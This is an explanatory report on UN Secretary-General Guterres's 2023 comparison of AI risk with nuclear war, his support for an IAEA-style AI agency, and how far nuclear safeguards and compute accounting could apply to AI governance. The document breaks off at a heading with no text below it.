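# António Guterres's 2023 comparison of AI with nuclear war and his support for an international AI agency

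## What did Guterres say on 12 June 2023, and whose warning was it?

On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), told reporters in New York that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat to humanity, one "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The wording comes from his prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023). He was passing on a warning that AI researchers and company heads had signed two weeks earlier, though some newspapers reported the comparison as his own. Strictly, an existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, but speakers at the UN often use the phrase more loosely. Guterres had called the press conference to talk about lies and hatred on social media. Answering questions there, he also said he would favour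 an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that governments do not use it to make weapons.

A Secretary-General has a large audience but very little power to command. The UN Charter makes him the chief administrative officer of the organisation, at the head of its permanent staff, the Secretariat, and lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council. He can publish proposals, convene meetings and appoint advisers, but only the Member States, the governments that belong to the UN, can pass laws or create a new international agency. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the transcript of the press conference, records an example Guterres gave himself. He had repeatedly appealed for a ban on weapons that kill without human agency, but only Member States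 could turn that appeal into international law. When he repeats a warning about AI, he is likewise asking for attention from governments that are free to ignore him.

### A speech about social media

Guterres spoke at the launch of a policy brief, "Information Integrity on Digital Platforms", the eighth in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2023) series. He distinguished disinformation, which people spread to deceive and do harm, from misinformation, which they pass on in good faith. He also included hate speech, which attacks people for who they are. He cited a 2022 survey of UN peacekeepers in which 70 per cent said that false information was having at least a moderate impact on their work, and 75 per cent said it affected their safety and security.

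Guterres proposed a code of conduct built on nine principles. Governments would refrain from spreading disinformation and from blanket internet shutdowns. Platforms would open their data to researchers and give up business models that put engagement above human rights, privacy and safety. Advertisers would keep their ads away from false and hateful material. The code would be voluntary, and Guterres told reporters that he would issue it himself after consultations, without a vote in the General Assembly. Heidi Beirich, co-founder of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, doubted that it would work. She told the Associated Press that voluntary codes had already failed to rein in the companies and that the UN could not enact the legislation the problem called for (Lederer, 2023, *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies*).

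Guterres dealt with AI mainly in two of the brief's sixty numbered paragraphs, where he worried about deepfakes and about chatbots that state falsehoods convincingly. In the summary, he applied the phrase "existential risk to humanity" to large-scale disinformation that undermines established scientific facts. Because he used the phrase in this looser sense, he may not have meant literal extinction when he used similar words about AI at the launch.

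Guterres begins his prepared remarks by saying that technology is moving "at warp speed" and that the threats are keeping pace. He then calls the alarm bells over generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request) "deafening" and says they are loudest from the developers who designed it. The sentence about nuclear war comes next, followed by "We must take those warnings seriously." The passage on AI is four sentences and 56 words long, in a speech of about 830 words.

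Guterres next named three UN proposals, one of them an accord on the global governance of AI, and promised that they would offer multilateral solutions. But he said generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". In four consecutive sentences, each ending with "now", he said that online hate and lies were causing grave harm, feeding conflict, threatening democracy, and undermining public health and climate action. The rest of his remarks covered platforms, the attacks on UN missions, the failings of governments and companies, and the contents of the code. He mentioned AI only once more, when he asked that all AI applications be safe, ethical and respectful of human rights. The press release for the event, the United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), contains neither the nuclear comparison nor the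 word "extinction".

James Bays of Al Jazeera pointed out that Guterres had been quoting scientists and experts, and asked for his own assessment. According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres said that the opportunities in health, the environment and education were immense, and that the central problem was the "possible removal of human agency". He said he took the testimonies seriously, but that future catastrophes should not distract anyone from people already dying and losing their privacy. He ended by hoping that AI would not become "a monster that nobody will be able to control". This was the closest he came that day to a warning of his own. It was about the loss of human control, and he did not say how large the danger was or compare it to nuclear war.

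### From "alongside" to "on a par with"

Guterres did not name the document he had in mind. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked him about "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists, including its makers", and he answered without correcting her. Her description fits a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. That statement is the obvious source, though Guterres may also have been thinking of conversations, since he mentioned that the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had recently met his senior managers.

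The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the third Turing laureate, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed on the day of release.

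"Alongside" and "on a par with" mean different things. Listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority is a claim about what governments should work on. A person could agree with it while thinking the AI risk much larger than the nuclear one, or much smaller but still a priority, perhaps because so few people are working on it. Calling AI a threat on a par with nuclear war equates the sizes of the two dangers, which would require an estimate of each, and the signatories had offered none. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them.

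The stronger version predates Guterres's remarks. The Center for AI Safety headed its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Fortune (2023) wrote that same day of threats to humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Roose opened his article with a warning that AI "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity" and that people should consider it a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Guterres's sentence contains both "existential threat to humanity" and "on a par with", and neither phrase is in the statement. His speechwriters probably worked from the press coverage, though that is a guess from the wording.

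Guterres's version also omitted Roose's "might one day" and the mention of pandemics. The Center's press release had referred to "advanced, future AI systems", but Guterres applied the warning to generative AI, which people were already using.

Even signatories could read the original statement in different ways. Two days after its release, the security expert Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI threatened human extinction. He had signed because he put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic, and he conceded that he should have looked harder at the word "extinction". He therefore accepted roughly the comparison of size that Guterres would make, but rejected the claim that AI threatened human existence. We cannot tell from the word "alongside" or the list of 350 names how many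 other signatories read the statement as he did.

Some news coverage attributed the experts' warning to Guterres himself. The Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) carried the headline "AI threat similar to nuclear war risk: says UN chief" and opened by reporting that Guterres had said AI represents such a threat. It mentioned that he was citing experts only in the second sentence. Other outlets were more careful. The Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*, a report from the German agency dpa, attributed the warning to scientists and experts, and MalaysiaNow (2023) put the proposed agency in its headline instead. Fortune's headline for Lederer's report described Guterres as "terrified" of AI becoming a monster of hate and lies, which conflated his worry about control with his complaint about social media.

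The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 11* cited Guterres's call to take the warnings seriously as a sign that global leaders were concerned. He was concerned, but he was responding to the Center's own campaign, so his statement adds no independent evidence about how large the risk is.

### The quarrel over extinction and present harm

Critics were already objecting to such warnings before Guterres spoke. On 15 May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's public warnings by asking readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the day of the statement, developed the criticism further, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories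 thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. If they thought the danger depended on a further scientific advance, as most of them probably did, then the harms already under way should come first. Lazar and colleagues also expected people who misuse AI to do damage long before any AI acted on its own, and they distrusted industry leaders whose proposed regulations would cement their own power.

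The journal Nature made a related case in an editorial that June. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for one, which suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They said such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in *Nature and the Machines* to dispute it. *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, in Popular Science, quotes a critic who called the statement "self-serving hype".

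The signatories denied that anyone had to choose between addressing current harms and preventing extinction. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety had called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. Bengio gave the fullest answer in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he asked whether the world should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that the same audits, tests and oversight would help guard against both discrimination by current systems and catastrophe from later ones. He also thought the critics were wrong about the politics, because attention to extinction had done more for the regulation of current harms than any earlier effort, and he pointed to recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

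Bengio answers the critics better on urgency than on power. Lazar and colleagues posed a choice between a danger so close that the laboratories must shut and one so distant that it can wait. This leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for, which was Bengio's position. He gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms people across a vast array of tasks, and stressed how slowly governments adapt. He largely agreed with the critics about the companies' self-interest, warning that preventive policies must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms or towards them is an empirical question, and in 2023 both sides were mostly arguing from what seemed plausible.

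Guterres had made both points within a minute of each other. His remark that something "must not distract us" could have come from the critics, and his call to "take those warnings seriously" was what the signatories had asked for. He spent far more time on present harm.

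## How did Guterres come to favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA?

OpenAI proposed an international AI authority like the IAEA three weeks before Guterres said he would favour one. It did so in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a blog post published on 22 May by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence, which usually refers to AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

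### A regulator for systems that did not yet exist

The founders wanted the authority to cover any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce it before any international body existed. They also suggested that the world might agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement.

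OpenAI's founders wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, because the founders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. Such an agency would not have regulated ChatGPT and would have done little about the deepfakes and chatbot falsehoods in Guterres's policy brief. The exemption suited OpenAI, which sold such systems, but it would also have covered smaller firms and open-source projects, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to shut out competitors.

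OpenAI used the danger of AI as a direct argument for an agency. Its founders wrote that the possibility of existential risk meant "we can't just be reactive", and gave nuclear energy as a familiar example of a technology with this property. Altman made the same connection in Abu Dhabi a few days before Guterres spoke. *OpenAI CEO suggests global agency like UN’s nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, quotes him as saying "We face existential risk" and reports that he suggested the IAEA as a model for oversight.

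Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, was the most prominent politician to take an interest. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two days after OpenAI published its post. On 3 June The Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA, and NDTV's *Rishi Sunak considers global AI watchdog to oversee threats* repeated the story. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* describes a plan that Sunak was taking to Washington that week for such a watchdog, an AI summit in Britain and an international research body linked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

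Sunak said much less in public. On the morning of Guterres's press conference, he said in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He confirmed the summit but did not mention the IAEA. On 4 July the MP Greg Clark asked him whether the summit was for like-minded countries or for all, like the IAEA, whose members include China and Russia. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Sunak replied, "We are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI", and added that such things were "long into the distance".

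Since Clark had asked about membership, Sunak may have been thinking more about the difficulty of bringing in rival powers than about the agency itself. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* interpreted his answer that way. In either case, his support had cooled or had never been as firm as the June reports implied. At the same hearing he said the existential risk from AI had to be taken seriously, so he evidently saw no contradiction in accepting the warning and putting off the agency.

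### What Guterres told reporters

Guterres discussed the agency while answering Edith Lederer's question about the letter from 350 scientists. She asked whether the UN should use the September gathering of world leaders to start a discussion on AI and disinformation. According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres replied that the UN would not compete with the summit a Member State had already announced, meaning Sunak's, and that any summit needed "serious work" beforehand. He mentioned a scientific advisory board that he was about to appoint and an advisory body on AI that he planned to create after September. He then said that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, if Member States took the initiative.

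When Lederer asked him to expand, Guterres repeated that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat". He thought the model "could be very interesting" because the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions". He did not say what an AI agency would inspect, which companies it would cover or what would happen to those that broke its rules. In a week when dozens of UN operations were cutting their work, PassBlue's *Trending UN News* (2023) pointed out that he had not said how governments would pay for it either.

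His remarks just before the follow-up help explain why expertise came first. He said that governments had underfunded their public administrations for decades, and that states and international organisations now struggled to compete with the platforms in science and technology. An agency with its own specialists would help close that gap.

He was more doubtful about regulation. When Linda Fasulo of NPR asked what the first steps should be, he said it was "practically impossible" to settle on a permanent regulatory framework, because the field moves so quickly that norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He wanted treaties for a few red lines, such as autonomous weapons, and continually revised codes of conduct and other non-binding norms for the rest. He therefore probably did not have in mind OpenAI's inspectorate, which would have the power to hold back a new system. His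 praise for an agency whose regulatory functions were "limited" is also consistent with support for a weaker body.

Guterres said that the idea had come up in "several sectors" and "on different platforms", and did not credit OpenAI with it. *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), a Reuters report published by Global News, described him as backing a proposal by some AI executives. The idea probably did come from them, since Altman had recently met Guterres's senior managers and Pamela Falk of CBS mentioned OpenAI's proposal in her question. Guterres answered her that the people at the front line of AI were the first to say that regulation was needed, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". He added that it would be a disaster if developers refused regulation or if the matter were left to governments alone. He favoured the IAEA model that OpenAI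 had named, but did not commit himself to the powers that OpenAI had proposed for the agency.

### Did the nuclear comparison lead him to the agency?

Readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that Guterres wanted a nuclear-style agency because he thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. The Oman Observer and the Ghana News Agency each covered the comparison and the agency in one short story. Reuters reported his support for the agency alongside his remark about deafening alarm bells, but left out the sentence on nuclear war. The connection had some basis, since Lederer had mentioned the scientists' letter in the question that led Guterres to discuss the agency, and OpenAI had justified its own proposal by existential risk.

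What Guterres said on 12 June gives the inference little support. In his prepared remarks, he followed the warning with three UN proposals, including a Global Digital Compact (an agreement on shared principles for digital technology), but none was for an agency. The reasons he gave for the IAEA model were expertise and some regulatory power, which would suit an agency dealing with much smaller dangers just as well. He did not mention the IAEA again when James Bays asked him about the comparison. The choice of a nuclear body as the model can also be explained without his comparison, since OpenAI had already proposed the same model in May.

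*UN / GUTERRES INFORMATION INTEGRITY* (2023), a four-minute package for broadcasters from the UN's video service, UNifeed, includes Guterres's comparison of AI with nuclear war and his remark about a monster that nobody can control, but does not mention the agency. Guterres had said that he would look favourably on an agency if governments proposed it, but some news reports made his support sound firmer. The Oman Observer reported that the UN was considering setting up a watchdog itself, and the Ghana News Agency wrote that he had "called for the creation of a regulatory body".

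The developers' warnings probably made both Guterres and the reporters more willing to talk about an agency. He did not argue that day that the size of the danger made an agency necessary, but he came much closer to doing so five weeks later.

### The Security Council speech of July 2023

Britain, which held the presidency of the Security Council in July 2023, called the Council's first formal meeting on AI for 18 July. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, expected members to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI, according to its preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Guterres briefed the Council alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

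In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) spent much longer on the dangers than he had in June. He warned that terrorists, criminals and states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. He also mentioned malfunctioning systems, and called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He again cited developers' warnings, which he described as being about "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". This time he did not compare the danger to nuclear war, and he now placed the largest risks in the future.

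Later in the speech, Guterres made his own argument that AI's danger was a reason to support a new agency. He took the UN Charter's reference to protecting succeeding generations as a mandate to bring everyone together to reduce long-term global risks. He said that "AI poses just such a risk" and immediately added, "I therefore welcome calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity. This claim was milder than the one about nuclear war, because a long-term global risk need not threaten human existence. Just before this argument, he had given another reason, that the need for global standards made the UN the ideal place to govern AI.

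The United Nations' official summary of the debate, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, keeps only Guterres's reason about global standards. It attaches his "therefore" to that reason and omits both the creators' warning of existential risks and the organisations he had named as models. These omissions make his proposal look more routine than it was.

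He named three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). ICAO is a UN agency that sets common standards for air safety and navigation, which governments apply through their own laws. The IPCC has scientists assess published climate research for governments, and it makes no rules. An AI body like the IPCC would have no power over companies or countries, whereas one like the IAEA would need governments to admit inspectors. Because Guterres offered the three as alternatives, a government could welcome the new entity while picturing only a panel that writes reports. He may have done this deliberately to keep the support of more governments, but it made his proposal vaguer than it had been in June.

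The functions he listed were similarly broad. The entity would help countries get the most benefit from AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would gather expertise for governments that lacked it, a point he had already made to reporters, and could support joint research on AI tools for sustainable development. "Monitoring" could include inspections, but he did not mention audits, licences or limits on deployment. OpenAI had wanted its proposed authority to deal with little besides existential risk, whereas Guterres also included present harms and economic development.

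He did not name the Member States whose calls he welcomed. Britain is the obvious candidate, but Sunak had told Parliament two weeks earlier that such an agency was a long way off. In the UN's summary, James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, calls for global governance of AI and promises a summit but does not mention an agency. Manuel Gonçalves of Mozambique asked for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI. Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against making them too rigid. Clark urged governments to develop ways of testing AI systems for misuse and safety flaws, which would not require a new international body.

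Guterres set no date for the agency. His immediate step was to convene the advisory body, which he expected to report on options by the end of the year. He was more definite about lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted governments to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a binding ban on those that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

Before Guterres named any models for an AI agency, he told the Council why AI would be hard to govern. He said that powerful AI systems were already widely available to the public, and that AI tools, "unlike nuclear material and chemical and biological agents", could move around the world leaving very little trace. He also said that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. All three points make the IAEA a harder model to follow, because its inspectors deal with governments and keep track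 of physical material. Guterres recommended it a few minutes later without saying how an AI agency would overcome these difficulties.

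## How does the IAEA work, and how far could AI be governed in the same way?

The IAEA checks governments' nuclear records roughly as an auditor checks a company's accounts. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The agency calls this system of records, inspections and monitoring "safeguards". The system developed over decades, and in 1957 the IAEA was much weaker than the agency people usually have in mind when they propose an equivalent for AI.

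### From voluntary to compulsory safeguards

According to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, 81 countries approved the IAEA's founding Statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957. The Statute could take effect only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of the leading nuclear countries (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States).

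The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve a military purpose. The drafters expected the agency to hold nuclear material and supply it to members, so it would have been able to withhold material from a government that broke the rules. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that safeguards cover. But the Statute applies safeguards only to the agency's own projects and to activities for which governments request them.

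A separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025), though three of the treaty's members still lacked the required agreement. Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

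Inspectors report a breach to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member countries. The Board calls on the government to correct the breach and informs the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also cut off its assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend the country's membership rights. Most of these penalties matter only to a government that wants the agency's help.

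A government can still refuse inspections. The IAEA can then report what it no longer knows, which is useful, but it cannot force the government to let inspectors in. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026). War damaged some of Iran's nuclear sites that month, and inspectors could not get into them afterwards. A report by the IAEA (2026) quotes Iran's reply of February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any action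 by the Council, voted against.

Safeguards are also loosest in the countries with the largest arsenals. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have only "voluntary offer" agreements. Each government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, the agency selects some to inspect, and the government may withdraw material on agreed terms. In its annual summary of inspections, the IAEA therefore limits its conclusion about these countries to "selected facilities".

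This arrangement makes sense for a system meant to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb, but much less sense for AI. An AI agency that closely copied the IAEA would inspect most of the world and largely exempt the leading AI powers, presumably the United States and China, even though the developers who signed the 2023 warning were worried about the most advanced systems.

### A shortfall of eight kilograms

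The IAEA measures danger in "significant quantities". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses during manufacture. Inspectors look for missing plutonium by calculating the "material unaccounted for":

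material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, adds 100 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should then have 30 kg. Inspectors check the containers against the plant's list, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria. They find 22 kg. The difference is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

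Some discrepancy is normal, because nobody can measure plutonium in liquids and powders exactly. The glossary gives an expected error of 1 per cent for this type of plant, or about 1 kg on the 100 kg that passed through, so the operator would have to explain a gap of 8 kg. At a plant handling 1,000 kg, however, the expected error would be about 10 kg, and the same gap might be only measurement error. The agency therefore also uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits.

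To decide how often to visit, inspectors use estimates of how long it would take to turn nuclear material into a weapon component. The glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel.

An inventory could not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what the model has learned and that a computer needs to run it. An inspector would find the same files on the same machines, and the material unaccounted for would be zero, even though a second working model now existed somewhere else. Plutonium can be in only one place, so its absence from a store is evidence that somebody has it, but copying a file leaves nothing missing. The developer's security records might reveal the copying. Guterres pointed to this problem when he said that AI tools leave little trace.

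Even an inspector who could find every copy of a model would have no threshold to apply, because governments have not agreed on an amount of computing or a test score that corresponds to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium.

### Counting chips instead of models

Many proposals therefore involve counting the hardware used to train AI. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and a chip, like a lump of plutonium, can be in only one place at a time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as equivalent to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain.

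Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses. The agency looks for declared nuclear material that has gone missing, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Baker and colleagues would likewise check that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims, that known data centres are not running other large-scale work, and that no large data centre has gone undeclared. They call the method "compute accounting", where "compute" means computing power.

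A rough calculation for a data centre resembles the plutonium example. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips can provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If the operator declares training runs and customer services that used 36 million, 7.2 million remain, equivalent to about 3,333 chips running continuously. Idle time and repairs might explain the gap. If they did not, inspectors would know that a large amount of computing had gone undeclared, but not what it was used for.

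Arithmetic alone cannot confirm the declared part. Baker and colleagues describe six methods for doing so, designed to be largely independent so that a weakness in one would not undermine the rest. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and external sensors such as power meters, combined with checks on whether the declared work is reproducible. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. All six would have to work without exposing models, data or code, which companies and governments guard closely.

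Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. This keeps inspectors away from universities, small firms and home computers. It also leaves out small-scale use of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), which they concede may be dangerous too. Counting chips would reveal a large training run or a service with millions of users, but little about what happened to a model after someone copied or published its weights. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

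The threshold would also need to keep falling. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take the equivalent of 1,000 two years later and 100 two years after that. An agency with a fixed threshold would detect each new generation of models when it first appeared but miss later models that could do the same things.

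In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the methods relying on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical methods needed substantial research and, in many cases, equipment that nobody had built. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, viewed the technology similarly but were more hopeful about the near term, because physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

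That substitution makes the politics harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Satellites would be less useful for AI, because they can help locate a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. The same paper proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters of chips. Inspectors might examine a random selection of chips or racks to confirm that remote monitoring equipment was intact, without seeing any of the company's work.

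### Disagreement over the danger and the rules

Three days before Guterres's press conference, the non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart published a response to OpenAI's proposal, *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that urgent threats had driven the growth of nuclear safeguards, and that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, so he wanted work on that question to continue. His objection applies equally to the comparison with nuclear war, because governments already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city when the IAEA was founded in 1957, while the evidence they were given in the 2023 statement was the opinion of several hundred experts.

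Baker and colleagues think agreement could come quickly. They suggest "today's debated view that AI poses risks on par with nuclear war" might become a consensus after a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental results. They point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to do the research on verification beforehand, but an agreement prompted by an attack would come too late to prevent that attack.

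Nuclear history also suggests that agreement on the danger is not enough. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping the bomb's spread. The IAEA historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after 1945 to build. Compulsory safeguards took even longer. AI is developing so quickly that if an AI agency took as long to set up, its first rules might cover systems that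 were no longer in use.

Another common objection is that companies, not governments, build AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments two. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because the IAEA also inspects plants that companies run. The state signs the agreement and binds the operators on its territory, and Baker and colleagues assume the same arrangement for AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would extend a system of standards, licences and legal liability to the international level. Ho and colleagues add that countries could refuse AI products from places that did not meet the standards, much as they bar flights from jurisdictions that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified. The companies' political power does matter, however. Baker and colleagues cite reporting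 that American technology lobbyists helped turn Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead.

AI's general-purpose nature is a more serious difficulty, and one of the reasons Afina and Lewis (2023) concluded in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the nuclear model would suit AI badly. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical criteria. Ore in a mine is exempt from safeguards, for instance, and uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as material for direct use in a weapon. AI has no equivalent criteria, because the same capabilities can help a chemist find a drug or make a poison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

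Inspectors could count chips, but governments would still have to decide what to forbid. Baker and colleagues leave that question aside and call it a "critical open challenge". A treaty could perhaps begin with requirements that don't depend on drawing a line between safe and dangerous AI, such as disclosing large training runs and testing the resulting models before release. But a test would eventually give a worrying result, and governments would need to have agreed beforehand what to do about it.

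Ho and ten co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would start by setting safety standards and helping governments to apply them, and might monitor compliance later. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, which they called "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards", and they expected agreement to become harder as monitoring grew more intrusive. They acknowledged that international standards usually take a long time to write, and suggested working with expert bodies that move faster.

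This is closer to the IAEA of 1957, and to what Guterres had praised in June 2023, than to the inspectorate that grew out of the 1968 treaty. The early IAEA could offer members help with a technology that few of them had. Most people can already use AI without joining anything, so an AI agency would have less to bargain with unless it controlled access to the newest models or to computing power, both of which Ho and colleagues suggest as incentives. The agency could start work before the problem of verification was solved, but until then it would have to rely on the largest developers' own assurances that they were following its standards.

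## What has the UN set up since, and what does Guterres ask for now?

Since 2023, governments have created two UN bodies for AI: a panel of scientists and a forum for discussion. Neither can inspect a data centre or penalise a company. Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, now wants governments to add a common framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. This would cover some of what an agency would do, but he no longer asks for an agency by name.

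### Seven recommendations, none for an agency

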